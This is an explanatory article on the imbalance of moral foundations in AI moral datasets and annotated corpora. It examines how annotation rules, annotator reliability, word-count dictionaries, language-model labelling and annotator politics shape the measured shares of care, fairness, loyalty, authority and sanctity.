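# Why moral datasets for AI contain more harm and fairness than loyalty, authority and sanctity

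## Moral foundations and the datasets they are used to describe

A moral dataset is a collection of situations or statements with moral judgments attached, which researchers use to train a language model or to test how well it judges right and wrong. An entry might describe someone who keeps the extra change a clerk gave them by mistake, along with a judgment of that act. In many of these datasets, most entries concern people who hurt or cheat one another, and far fewer concern people who betray a group, defy a superior or defile something sacred. The terms for describing this imbalance come from moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later.

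### The theory and its five foundations

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed moral foundations theory in 2004, in an article that Haidt calls his first statement of it. Haidt then developed the theory with Jesse Graham and others.

Moral foundations theory began as a reaction against a narrow definition of morality. Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded modern moral psychology, had treated moral development as a growing understanding of justice. Carol Gilligan replied in 1982 that care for particular people was a separate basis of ethics, and most of the field came to accept both. Kohlberg's student Elliot Turiel defined the moral domain as judgments of "justice, rights, and welfare". According to *When Morality Opposes Justice* (Haidt and Graham, 2007), nearly everyone in these debates agreed that morality is about protecting individuals, and so regarded food taboos and duties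 to one's elders as mere conventions.

Anthropologists had trouble reconciling this with what they saw. Haidt and Graham point to the Old Testament, the Koran, Confucius and almost any ethnography of a non-Western society, all of which give a lot of space to rules about group loyalty, respect for elders, food and sex. Richard Shweder, whose work they built on, found that Brahmins in India thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. Shweder sorted moral talk into three "ethics": autonomy, which protects individuals and their choices; community, which protects families and institutions; and divinity, which protects the soul from degradation. In this scheme, Kohlberg and Turiel had described only the ethic of autonomy.

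Haidt and Joseph wanted to identify the psychology behind moral talk. They went through lists of virtues from many cultures and looked for concerns that were widespread and had a plausible, published evolutionary explanation. They concentrated on four and suggested in a footnote that loyalty was probably a fifth. Haidt and Graham compare the foundations to taste buds. Everyone has the foundations, but cultures differ in which virtues they build on them.

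The table below lists the five moral foundations, with the origins Haidt and Graham propose for them and an everyday example of each. The examples come from *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), by Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, who wrote them for their annotators. Annotators are the people, often paid online crowdworkers, who write or label the items in a dataset.

| Foundation | Concern | Proposed origin | Everyday example |
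|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Pain and suffering, kindness and cruelty | Mammalian parenting | It is mean to tell someone that another person is better looking |
| Fairness | Justice, rights, reciprocity | Cooperation between unrelated individuals | It is wrong to copy another student's exam answers |
| Loyalty | Obligations to group, family and nation | Life in small bands of kin | It is rude for a cheerleader to boo her own team |
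| Authority | Deference to tradition and to legitimate superiors | Life in hierarchies | It is rude to walk off while your boss is talking to you |
| Sanctity | Purity, degradation and the sacred | Disgust, as a guard against contamination | It is disgusting to pee in a crowded public pool |

The swimming pool is a mild example of sanctity. The foundation, which many papers call purity, also covers chastity, religious food laws and the idea that the body is a temple.

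Haidt added liberty, the resentment people feel at being dominated, to the list in his 2012 book *The Righteous Mind*. A typical liberty rule is that nobody should tell a partner what to do with their own body. In 2023, *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, by Atari, Haidt and colleagues, split fairness into equality, the concern for equal treatment and equal shares, and proportionality, the concern that rewards match what people put in. Dividing a team's bonus evenly satisfies equality but violates proportionality if one member did most of the work. Critics had complained that the theory neglected equality, and survey research had already shown that people's views on the two vary separately, so someone who cares little about one doesn't necessarily care much about the other. The best-known moral datasets predate the split, so "fairness" in them means the undivided category.

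In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009) divide the foundations into two groups, the grouping that matters most for the datasets. They argue that moral systems exist to hold selfishness in check and commonly do so in two ways. The individualizing foundations, care and fairness, protect individuals directly and teach people to respect each other's rights. The binding foundations, loyalty, authority and sanctity, strengthen groups and tie people into roles and duties. Although a person can keep clean alone, Graham and colleagues class sanctity as binding because rules about food and pollution also mark who belongs to the group and train people to restrain their appetites.

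### The questionnaire and the political finding

Researchers mostly use the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) to measure how much weight a person gives each foundation. The widely used 2008 version, by Graham, Haidt and Nosek, has two parts. In the first, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The considerations include whether someone was cruel, betrayed their group or did something disgusting. In the second, respondents rate how much they agree, also from 0 to 5, with statements such as "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn."

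Each foundation has six items, three in each part. Each item is scored from 0 to 5, and the foundation's score is their sum, from 0 to 30. Two further items, including one on whether it matters morally that someone was good at math, identify people who are not paying attention. Some researchers divide the sum by six to return to a 0–5 scale, as the protocol for *The Effect of Moral Congruence of Calls to Action* does. The MFQ has no liberty items, so researchers who want them add their own. *Political orientation, moral foundations, and COVID-19 social distancing* used nine.

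The average politically moderate American scores 20.2 for care, 20.5 for fairness, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for sanctity. A tilt toward the individualizing foundations, care and fairness, is therefore normal even among moderates.

Politics then widens or narrows the gap. Graham and colleagues ran four studies with different methods:

- 1,613 volunteers from several countries rated the relevance of moral concerns, using an early version of the questionnaire.
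- 2,212 people in the United States took a similar survey, which also had them agree or disagree with moral statements.
- 8,193 visitors to a website named the price at which they would kick a dog in the head, renounce their citizenship or do other things that violate a foundation.
- The last study counted foundation-related words in sermons from liberal and conservative churches.

In all four, liberals put most of their weight on care and fairness, while conservatives spread theirs more evenly over the five.

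These differences were only of degree, and people across the whole political spectrum rated care and fairness as highly relevant. Conservatives came close to weighting those two foundations and the other three equally, but they did not rank the other three higher. In the study with prices, once the researchers controlled for age, gender, education and religious attendance, conservatives asked for slightly more money than liberals even on care and fairness. A much larger replication also gave little support to the sermon result. Other researchers have, however, reproduced the survey pattern several times. This pattern is why critics of moral datasets are interested in annotators' politics.

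Graham and colleagues describe the MFQ's relevance ratings as people's theories about their own judgment, which may differ from how they judge actual cases. Atari and colleagues say that MFQ scores do not compare well across countries. This was one of their reasons for writing a revised questionnaire, the MFQ-2, with data from 25 populations.

### How a moral dataset is made

Four moral datasets come up again and again in this literature.

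Forbes and colleagues' Social-Chem-101 contains 292,000 rules of thumb, or one-sentence norms, such as "It's rude to run the blender at 5am". Annotators wrote the rules in response to 104,000 everyday situations and marked the moral foundations that each rule involves.

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples. Crowdworkers wrote most of them for the dataset. Its sections follow the divisions of ethical theory (justice, virtue, deontology, utilitarianism and commonsense morality), and it has no moral foundation labels.

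For *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) gathered 32,766 anecdotes from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, along with about 627,000 verdicts from readers. A companion set has 10,000 pairs of actions with crowdworkers' votes on which is less ethical. Neither set has moral foundation labels.

*The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022) contains 38,000 exchanges in which a chatbot answers a question from Reddit, and 99,000 rules of thumb that annotators wrote about the answers. The annotators labelled their own rules with six moral foundations, including liberty.

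Forbes and colleagues drew the situations in Social-Chem-101 from post titles on the Reddit forums r/AmItheAsshole and r/confessions, headlines from the advice column Dear Abby, and sentences from a corpus of short everyday stories. They shortened the r/AmItheAsshole titles to one-line situations by removing openings like "AITA for".

An annotator then read the situation and wrote one to five rules of thumb for it, as if explaining the basics of good behavior to a five-year-old. Each rule had to contain a judgment and an action and make sense without the situation. For example, if the situation was someone telling her husband not to buy his dream boat, "It's mean to squash someone's dreams" would meet these requirements, but "Boats are expensive" would not.

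In the last step, an annotator, usually not the one who wrote the rule, picked out the action and recorded whether it was legal, how much cultural pressure surrounded it, how many people would agree with the rule, and which moral foundations fit. The annotator could choose several foundations or none.

The foundation label belongs to the rule, and a situation gets a label only through the rules somebody wrote about it. The choice of source, the choice of which norm to write down, and the choice of category can each shift the mix of foundations.

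Scruples and ETHICS do not come with foundation labels, so anyone who wants to know how much of either concerns loyalty has to add them. Scruples has no rules of thumb, and its labels come from readers' votes. For the short commonsense scenarios in ETHICS, workers invented situations to fit a verdict, writing one in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not. Other workers then judged the scenarios independently, and Hendrycks and colleagues discarded those with low agreement.

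Foundation-labelled corpora are a separate kind of resource, made up of ordinary text that annotators have marked for the moral foundations it expresses. Researchers build them to train software to detect moral language. The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus has 35,108 tweets and ten labels, a virtue and a vice for each foundation. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar set of 16,123 Reddit comments, with separate labels for equality and proportionality.

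Both Scruples and this Reddit corpus draw on r/AmItheAsshole. Scruples pairs a person's story with the verdict on what that person did, while the Reddit corpus labels comments by the moral concern in their wording. If a commenter calls a politician a traitor to France, annotators can give the comment a loyalty label without deciding whether the politician betrayed anyone. The proportions of moral concerns in such a corpus also depend heavily on how its makers chose the text. Moral language was so rare in the raw comments that Trager and colleagues drew half of their sample from the comments that scored highest for moral vocabulary.

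### From one punch to several foundations

Forbes and colleagues use the situation "punching a friend who stole from me" to show how rules of thumb work. They give four rules for it and say whom each one addresses, but they print no foundation labels for them. The labels in the last column of this table therefore come from applying the definitions above, not from Social-Chem-101.

| Rule of thumb | Whom it addresses | Best-fitting foundation |
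|---|---|---|
| It is unacceptable to injure a person | The narrator | Care |
| People should not steal from others | The friend | Fairness |
| It is bad to betray a friend | The friend | Loyalty |
| It is OK to want to take revenge | The narrator | Fairness, or none |

Only the first rule is really easy to label. Ziems and colleagues list the second, "It is bad to steal," as an example of fairness, but an annotator could also tick care because theft hurts its victim.

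How to label the third rule depends on what loyalty covers. Forbes and colleagues define it by obligations to group, family and nation, and a friend is none of these. Haidt and Graham place relationships between pairs of individuals under the ethic of autonomy, because these relationships are about the other person's welfare. On a strict reading, betraying a friend might therefore belong with care. In practice, an annotator who sees the word "betray" in the rule and a category named "Loyalty/Betrayal" will probably choose that category. The instructions for the Moral Integrity Corpus would support that choice, since they give "You shouldn't flake on your friends" as an example of loyalty.

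Revenge is the hardest to assign to a foundation. It is retaliation for a wrong, which makes it close to reciprocity and therefore to fairness. Under the 2023 revision, it is even closer to proportionality, which includes punishment in line with guilt. Another annotator could reasonably assign it no foundation.

The rules written about this one punch involve care, fairness and loyalty. Authority is missing only because nobody wrote a rule that involves it, such as "You should go to the police instead of settling it yourself", which would suit the situation just as well.

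The moral foundation assigned to a rule can depend on how the rule is worded. In an example from Ziems and colleagues, someone asks a chatbot whether it ever smokes marijuana illegally, and the chatbot replies that it does, to relax and to help with anxiety. The researchers label the rule of thumb that using harmful substances is bad as care, and the rule that breaking the law is wrong as authority. They label a third rule, that people may try recreational drugs, as liberty, and a fourth, that people should be able to use any medical treatment that works, as both care and liberty. Yet their instructions to annotators give "You shouldn't do drugs" as an example of *sanctity*. Two rules against the same behavior can therefore be assigned to an individualizing foundation (care) and a binding one (sanctity), apparently because one of them mentions harm.

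There are five rival explanations for why care and fairness take up so much more of these datasets than loyalty, authority and sanctity. The annotators may produce the imbalance, or the platforms that supply the situations may. The datasets may simply record the proportions found in daily life. Care and fairness may be what morality is about, in which case little is missing, or the datasets may leave out a real part of morality.

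## How large the imbalance is and how well it can be measured

Of the four best-known moral datasets, Social-Chem-101 (Forbes et al.) and the Moral Integrity Corpus (Ziems et al.) look like the best for measuring the imbalance, because their annotators recorded the foundations behind each rule of thumb. The other two, ETHICS and Scruples, have no foundation labels to count. But the papers that introduced Social-Chem-101 and the Moral Integrity Corpus show the foundation shares only in bar charts, without printing the percentages. The Moral Integrity Corpus paper does note that its bars add up to more than 100% and that sanctity is in the minority.

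Anyone can download the labels and count them, but they must first decide whether to count rules or sets of labels. Forbes and colleagues collected 365,000 sets of labels for 292,000 rules, because some rules had more than one annotator. For one analysis, 50 workers each labelled the same 400 rules. If the total includes those labels, counting sets gives each of these rules 50 times the weight of a rule that only one person labelled.

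### Shares in the foundation-labelled corpora

Exact figures exist for foundation-labelled corpora, which record the moral language in ordinary text. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports them for three corpora used to build Mformer, a program that detects moral foundations. The three are the Twitter and Reddit corpora and a set of sentences from about 1,000 news articles, mostly on politics. The table shows the percentage of items in which at least one annotator found each foundation.

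| Foundation | Twitter (34,987 tweets) | Reddit (17,886 comments) | News (34,262 sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 40.6 | 26.5 | 24.8 |
| Fairness | 35.9 | 29.5 | 24.2 |
| Loyalty | 31.1 | 11.1 | 24.4 |
| Authority | 33.4 | 19.2 | 24.9 |
| Sanctity | 22.3 | 9.8 | 19.9 |
| Sum | 163.3 | 96.1 | 118.2 |

Nguyen and colleagues counted the items in the released files, so their totals differ from the 35,108 tweets and 16,123 comments that the corpora's creators reported.

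Care and fairness are the two most common moral foundations on Twitter and Reddit, and sanctity is the least common everywhere. But the gap varies a lot. On Reddit, fairness is almost three times as common as loyalty, while on Twitter the two are less than five points apart.

The measured imbalance also depends on whether one compares single foundations or whole groups. There are three binding foundations and two individualizing ones, so the binding foundations would have 60% of the labels if all five were equally common. They have 42% on Reddit and 53% on Twitter. The Twitter total therefore makes binding concerns look more common, even though the average binding foundation appears in 29% of tweets and the average individualizing one in 38%.

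The news corpus has almost no imbalance. Authority leads care by a tenth of a point, and loyalty is slightly ahead of fairness. The balance may be due more to the annotation procedure than to the news itself. Each annotator received an article and a single foundation, and highlighted every passage that expressed that foundation. An annotator looking only for sanctity will probably find more of it than one choosing from five categories.

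### One annotator or most of them

The sums in the table can exceed 100% because an item can have several labels. They also depend on how many annotators must agree on a label. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a tweet warning that someone was engineering a race war in America. Two annotators chose only harm, which belongs to care, and one chose care and fairness. Nguyen and colleagues counted a label if any annotator chose it, so the tweet counts for both foundations. Under a majority rule, it would count only for care.

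An invented example shows how much this can matter. Three annotators label ten rules of thumb.

| Rule of thumb | Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't hit your brother | Care | Care | Care |
| Don't mock a grieving friend | Care | Care | Care, loyalty |
| Visit a sick neighbor | Care | Care | None |
| Don't jump the queue | Fairness | Fairness | Fairness, authority |
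| Split the bill evenly | Fairness | Fairness | None |
| Don't steal from your roommate | Fairness | Care, fairness | Loyalty |
| Don't badmouth your own team | Loyalty | Loyalty | Care |
| Do what your coach tells you | Authority | Authority | None |
| Don't turn up drunk to church | Sanctity | Authority | None |
| Don't swear at the dinner table | Authority | Sanctity | None |

The two rules turn these labels into very different totals.

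| Foundation | Any annotator | At least two of three |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 5 | 3 |
| Fairness | 3 | 3 |
| Loyalty | 3 | 1 |
| Authority | 4 | 1 |
| Sanctity | 2 | 0 |

Under the any-annotator rule, the binding foundations have nine labels and the individualizing foundations have eight. Under the majority rule, applied to the same annotations, the binding foundations have two labels and the individualizing foundations have six. Sanctity has none, and two of the ten items have no foundation label.

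The Reddit corpus allows the same comparison with real data, because Trager and colleagues counted a label only if at least half of a comment's annotators chose it. Under that rule, care appears in 12.6% of their 16,123 comments, authority in 6.5%, loyalty in 3.7% and sanctity in 2.0%. Care is therefore 6.3 times as common as sanctity and 3.4 times as common as loyalty, compared with 2.7 and 2.4 times when a single annotator's choice is enough. The two counts use slightly different versions of the corpus, but that is unlikely to explain much of the change.

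Fairness is harder to compare because Trager and colleagues split it into equality (8.2%) and proportionality (6.1%), which divides the annotators' votes under a majority rule. If one annotator chooses equality, another chooses proportionality and a third chooses neither, two of the three have seen a fairness concern, but neither label gets a majority.

A label is also more likely to count when a comment has more annotators. Under the any-annotator rule, one vote is enough no matter how many annotators there are. Trager and colleagues require two votes, whether a comment has three annotators or four. About half of the comments from r/europe had four annotators, compared with only a quarter of those from r/AmItheAsshole.

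The balance also varies widely between forums, which the overall percentages don't show. By majority vote, authority is more common than care in six of the twelve Reddit samples, all six political. In r/europe, loyalty also exceeds care, by 107 comments to 105. In r/neoliberal, care, equality and proportionality together have 180 labels, and loyalty, authority and sanctity have 178. In r/AmItheAsshole, by contrast, 343 comments concern care, 56 loyalty, 50 authority and 38 sanctity. Scruples and part of Social-Chem-101 draw on that forum, so these counts are probably the closest published figures to the mix in those datasets. However, they describe readers' comments rather than the stories being judged.

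### How reliable the labels are

Ziems and colleagues asked new annotators to label the rules in the Moral Integrity Corpus without seeing the conversations behind them. They report human performance on each foundation as an F1 score, which combines two kinds of accuracy. Suppose the reference labels mark 100 rules as sanctity, and a second annotator marks 80, of which 40 match. The annotator's precision is 40 out of 80, or 0.5, and their recall is 40 out of 100, or 0.4. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

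F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 0.44

That is a score of 44 on a scale from 0 to 100. The human scores in the Moral Integrity Corpus were 57.3 for care, 48.2 for loyalty, 37.8 for authority, 35.1 for fairness, 32.1 for liberty and 30.8 for sanctity.

These scores are low, but people scored higher on loyalty and authority than on fairness, so the binding foundations were not consistently less reliable than the individualizing ones. Sanctity scored lowest partly because rare categories tend to get lower F1 scores. Two people who ticked a category at random would score about 40 if each ticked it for 40% of the rules, but only about 5 if each ticked it for 5%.

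The labels must contain some regularity that a model can learn, even if individual people do not reproduce it well. ALBERT, a small language model that Ziems and colleagues trained on the labels, scored higher than the humans on every foundation, with 75.3 for care and 40.8 for sanctity.

Unreliable labels can shrink or enlarge the measured imbalance. For example, if care applies to 40% of rules and sanctity to 5%, the true ratio is 8 to 1. An annotator who misses 30% of the true cases of each and wrongly ticks 5% of the others would report care for 31% of rules and sanctity for about 8%, a ratio of less than 4 to 1. More than half of those sanctity labels would be mistakes, because the 95% of rules that don't involve sanctity leave many chances to tick it wrongly.

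With three such annotators making independent mistakes, the any-annotator rule gives 47% for care and 18% for sanctity, or 2.6 to 1. The majority rule gives 32% and 5%, or about 7 to 1. The real ratios in the Reddit corpus are close to these, at 2.7 and 6.3, but that doesn't prove that stray ticks explain the difference between the rules. Nguyen and colleagues think annotators are more likely to miss a foundation than to see one that isn't there, which is one reason they let a single vote count. They also wanted as many training examples as possible, a sensible aim that has little to do with measuring how common each foundation is. If annotators miss sanctity more often than care, a majority rule will exaggerate the imbalance.

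For the Reddit corpus, Trager and colleagues report mostly low values of Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. They report medium to high values of PABAK, which adjusts kappa for how rare a label is. But PABAK can be high for a rare label even when annotators never agree on where it applies. If two annotators each label 2% of comments as sanctity, but never the same comment, they still agree on the 96% that neither labeled. Their PABAK is 0.92, while their kappa is slightly below zero. High PABAK values may therefore mean only that annotators agree about where sanctity is absent.

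The moral datasets also appear to be missing labels. Nguyen and colleagues tested Mformer on Social-Chem-101 and the Moral Integrity Corpus, where it did worse than on short vignettes that psychologists wrote to illustrate the foundations. They attribute this to noisy labels. In Social-Chem-101, for instance, a rule that people should temper honesty with compassion has no care label. In the Moral Integrity Corpus, "It's wrong to fight in an unjust war" has no fairness label. Care and fairness are both *individualizing* foundations, so the labels that annotators miss are not limited to loyalty, authority and sanctity.

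### Where lying belongs

Even perfectly consistent annotators would produce different totals if their instructions differed. Before working on the Moral Integrity Corpus, annotators took a test in which the correct foundation for "Lying is wrong" was loyalty, but the instructions for the news corpus include liars among the people who violate fairness. Unity is also part of loyalty in the Moral Integrity Corpus but part of fairness in the news corpus.

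Lying is a common everyday wrong. If many rules of thumb concern honesty, the decision about how to classify lying could move loyalty ahead of fairness or behind it. The Moral Integrity Corpus also defines loyalty broadly in other ways, with examples that include not hanging up on people and trusting your spouse. A large loyalty share there would not necessarily mean that annotators had written much about duties to a nation or a team.

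### What word lists and language models get wrong

Researchers who cannot pay annotators often use a moral foundations dictionary, which assigns words to foundations, and count how often each foundation's words appear in a text. Nguyen and colleagues compared the three main dictionaries and found little overlap. Almost 90% of the words in the newest and largest, the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary, appear in neither of the other two.

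They also tested how well each method separates text with a given foundation from text without it. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a method scores a random example with the foundation higher than a random example without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The dictionaries scored between 0.54 and 0.69, depending on the foundation, while Mformer scored between 0.83 and 0.85.

The mistakes are easy to see in individual posts. In one, the narrator has given up on a sister who is addicted to meth and "refuses" to let anyone help her, and the word "refuses" counts as a point for authority. The second version of the dictionary, MFD 2.0, assigns "father" to authority, "mother" to care, "wife" to loyalty and "marry" to sanctity, so an ordinary account of a family argument can score for four foundations even if no one in it has done anything wrong. When Nguyen and colleagues analyzed r/AmItheAsshole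 posts about family and marriage, every foundation except fairness was prominent with MFD 2.0, but only loyalty was prominent with Mformer.

Word counts can also mislead when applied to academic writing. Papers at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, often discuss whether a system treats demographic groups equally. Because MFD 2.0 lists "group" under loyalty, a word count would find loyalty in a sentence about group fairness. This could make research about fairness look more evenly spread over the foundations than it is.

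Language models make different mistakes, and these can make a moderate imbalance look severe. In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, Skórski and Landowska (2025) had several models label the Twitter and Reddit corpora. On the tweets, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 25% of the care cases but 68% of the loyalty cases and 65% of the sanctity cases. Dividing its recall by its precision gives the ratio of its totals to the human ones. By this estimate, it would find care in about 50% of tweets, compared with 41% for human annotators, and loyalty in about 16%, compared with 31%.

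On Reddit, however, the same calculation shows that the model overcounts loyalty by about 30%, so there is no standard correction. Some of the apparent misses may also come from Skórski and Landowska's use of the any-annotator rule. If one of three annotators saw sanctity and the model agreed with the other two, the model was marked wrong.

### Other values in human-feedback data

Developers mainly use other material to turn a language model into an assistant, often human-feedback datasets, in which people compare a model's possible replies and pick the better one. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) audited three public datasets of roughly this kind. Instead of using moral foundations, the Purdue University team built a scheme of seven categories from work on human values that they found in nine journals in philosophy, ethics and the study of technology.

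Five researchers then labelled 6,501 examples from Anthropic's human-feedback dataset by hand. In a trial on 200 examples, they agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85 (1 would be perfect agreement).

| Value category | Share of 6,501 examples |
|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.7% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% |
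| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% |

Most of the data consists of people asking for information. For example, a question about where to get a flu shot counts as information seeking, and a question about which branch of the military is largest counts as wisdom and knowledge.

Obi and colleagues used these labels to train a classifier, which they ran on all of Anthropic's dataset and on two others, OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons, which has answers to factual questions, and a set of instructions with answers by GPT-4. The two information categories made up about 66% of the preferred conversations in Anthropic's data, 84% of the WebGPT data and 93% of the GPT-4 data. Justice and rights came last in all three, with 1.8%, 0.04% and 0.2%. When the researchers checked 500 of the classifier's decisions, 84% were correct, so the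 tiny differences between rare categories aren't very reliable, but the lead of the information categories is much too large to come from such errors.

The audit cannot show whether the imbalance exists in these datasets. Its scheme has no category for loyalty or sanctity, and its categories combine parts of different foundations. For example, "duty and accountability" covers both obeying the law, which resembles authority, and avoiding harm, which is care. The audit also gave each example only one label, so a factual question with a moral side had to be labeled either factual or moral.

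Even so, the results are a reason not to generalize from scenario datasets. Excluding the information categories, duty and accountability is the largest of the remaining five, at 29%, and justice and rights is the smallest, at 10%. Justice and rights is the closest counterpart to fairness, which is one of the two most common foundations on Twitter and Reddit.

These shares are also hard to connect to a model's values. A model trained on human feedback learns from the difference between the preferred reply and the rejected one, but in Anthropic's data the preferred and rejected conversations have almost identical shares. Justice and rights, for instance, is 1.76% of both. The two versions of a conversation usually differ only in the last reply, and the classifier processed at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words), so it may often have received the same text twice. The shares describe what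 people talked to the assistant about, so two datasets with the same share of conversations about disobeying a parent could reward opposite advice.

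## The view that annotators produce the imbalance

Annotators wrote the rules of thumb in Social-Chem-101 and the Moral Integrity Corpus and also chose the foundation labels. An annotator who seldom thinks about loyalty can therefore lower its share in two ways, by not writing rules about it and by not choosing it as a label for rules that involve it. If most annotators have the same moral priorities, the dataset will reflect those priorities, whatever the situations are about.

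A training example for Social-Chem-101 shows how much a rule depends on who writes it. The narrator is angry at a sister who skipped their father's funeral because of his criminal history. Forbes and colleagues gave workers the model rule that families may cut off contact with someone who commits serious crimes. Another writer might have said that children should honor their parents, even bad ones. Both rules are about family, so either could get a loyalty label, but only the second is clearly about authority, and few people would write it unless they believed it.

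### Who the annotators are

Among Forbes and colleagues' 137 workers, 89% identified as white and 7% as Black, 55% were women, 63% had no children, and 94% had spent ten or more years in the United States. All had passed a quiz on the guidelines, and the researchers then checked the workers' first rules by hand. Forbes and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset covers the norms of English-speaking North America.

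They did not report the workers' politics, but Ziems and colleagues did for the Moral Integrity Corpus. Its 186 annotators all lived in the United States. The 25% who leaned conservative produced 22% of the annotations. The annotators also filled in a short version of the MFQ, and their scores followed the political pattern that Graham and colleagues had found in 2009.

The annotator pool leans liberal, and its liberal members say that care and fairness matter most to them. To show that this produces the imbalance, we still need evidence that these annotators label the same text differently from other people. Comparing finished datasets cannot provide that evidence, because their texts differ as well as their annotators. Several studies have compared different annotators on the same text, but most measured something other than foundation labels.

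### Foundation labels on the same tweets

Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, studied foundation labels in the Twitter corpus, where three to eight of 23 trained annotators labelled each tweet. Agreement was low to moderate for every foundation, and noticeably lower for authority, loyalty and sanctity than for care and fairness.

Low agreement could just mean carelessness. To find out whether the annotators differed in consistent ways, Ren and colleagues trained three versions of a classifier based on BERT, a small language model from 2018. For each foundation, the classifier predicts whether an annotator will see a virtue, a vice or neither in a tweet.

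- The basic version makes the same prediction for every annotator.
- A second version adds three numbers per annotator, which record how readily that person chooses each of the three answers.
- The most flexible version learns a separate set of weights for each annotator, so that two people can react to different features of the same tweet.

Knowing who the annotator was improved the predictions for all five foundations, which would not happen if the disagreements were random mistakes. The scores below are F1 scores, averaged over the three answers.

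| Foundation | Same prediction for all | Three numbers per annotator | Separate weights per annotator | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 67.4 | 70.2 | 75.1 | 7.7 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | 71.1 | 74.9 | 5.2 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | 64.3 | 70.0 | 7.9 |
| Authority | 57.3 | 64.6 | 71.3 | 14.0 |
| Sanctity | 56.3 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 16.6 |

Ren and colleagues interpret this as a difference between binding and individualizing foundations. The results for authority and sanctity fit that interpretation, but loyalty, which is also a binding foundation, gained almost exactly as much as care, an individualizing one. Authority and sanctity also had the lowest scores to begin with, so they had more room to improve.

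For authority, the three extra numbers account for about half of the gain. Much of the disagreement about authority therefore arises because some annotators tick it often and others rarely. Replacing a few of the 23 annotators could noticeably change how much authority the corpus appears to contain.

This is the best evidence for the annotator explanation, but it has a large gap, because low agreement doesn't show whether annotators use a label too often or too rarely. A pool in which some annotators overuse sanctity and others underuse it would produce the same low agreement as a pool in which most people miss it. The creators of the Twitter corpus had collected the annotators' politics and MFQ scores, but Ren and colleagues could not get them, so the study can't show whether the people who rarely ticked authority were liberals. Some annotators also had no tweets in common, so one may have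 ticked authority more often than another partly because of the topics they were given.

### Judgments of the same rules and comments

Forbes and colleagues ran a similar test for Social-Chem-101. They used a regression on the 400 rules of thumb that 50 workers each labelled to see which worker characteristics predicted the answers. They estimated each worker's politics from how the worker's state had voted in the last four national elections. This measure is crude, since many liberals live in Republican states, and it probably makes political differences look smaller than they are.

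The regression covered four questions:

- How many people would agree with the rule?
- How many people would agree with its verdict on the action?
- How much cultural pressure surrounds the action?
- How good or bad is the action, according to the rule?

Women, city dwellers and workers in Democratic states expected more people to agree with the rules. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, note that people often overestimate how many others share their opinions. The rules may therefore have suited these groups slightly better, as one would expect if similar people had written them. But the differences were tiny. The largest coefficient for politics was 0.075, on the question about the verdict. Politics had no detectable effect on how good or bad workers rated an action, but this means little, because they were told to record the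 rule's verdict rather than their own.

None of the four questions is about moral foundations. But the workers ticked foundations on the same form, so the regression could be repeated for loyalty, authority and sanctity. That would test the annotator explanation much better than the published regression does.

Galarnyk and colleagues obtained the workers' demographic details from Forbes and reanalyzed the same 400 rules. The 50 workers for each rule came from a pool of 100, of whom 83 were white and 62 had a bachelor's degree. The workers' estimates of how many people would agree with a rule were no more consistent with each other than chance would predict (Krippendorff's alpha = -0.032). Individual workers evidently differed a lot, even though their demographics predicted very little.

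This matters for the rest of Social-Chem-101, where most rules had only one labeller. Individual quirks may not cancel out, even across 292,000 rules, because there were only 137 workers, who each provided almost 2,700 sets of labels on average. If a few prolific workers hardly ever ticked sanctity, they could lower its total share even if they had nothing else in common.

In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) asked 612 volunteers from many countries to rate how acceptable the actions were in 300 examples from an existing dataset, Social-Chem-101. Each group's average ratings were then compared with the dataset's own. The correlation was 0.76 for people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries, 0.54 for those from African and Islamic countries, and 0.45 for those from Latin America. College graduates matched the dataset most closely among education groups, as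 did white people among ethnic groups. Santy and colleagues conclude that datasets tend to align with the people who annotated them.

The low correlations are partly due to small samples. The English-speaking group gave 8,289 ratings, or about 28 per example, while the Latin American group gave 281, or fewer than one per example. An average of 28 ratings is much less noisy than a single rating, so it would correlate better with the dataset even if the two groups had identical views. Ratings from the countries that Santy and colleagues class as Confucian had a correlation of 0.75 with the dataset, despite numbering fewer than two per example, which suggests that distance from the United States does not always mean disagreement.

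Rating an action as good or bad is also different from labeling its moral foundation. In one of the examples, someone goes to church to practice their religion. Christians rated this as good and people with no religion rated it as okay, but both groups could still agree that the example is about sanctity. Two people may also both condemn an insult to a grandfather, one because it is cruel and the other because it is disrespectful to an elder. *NLPositionality* would record agreement between them, although they would choose different foundations.

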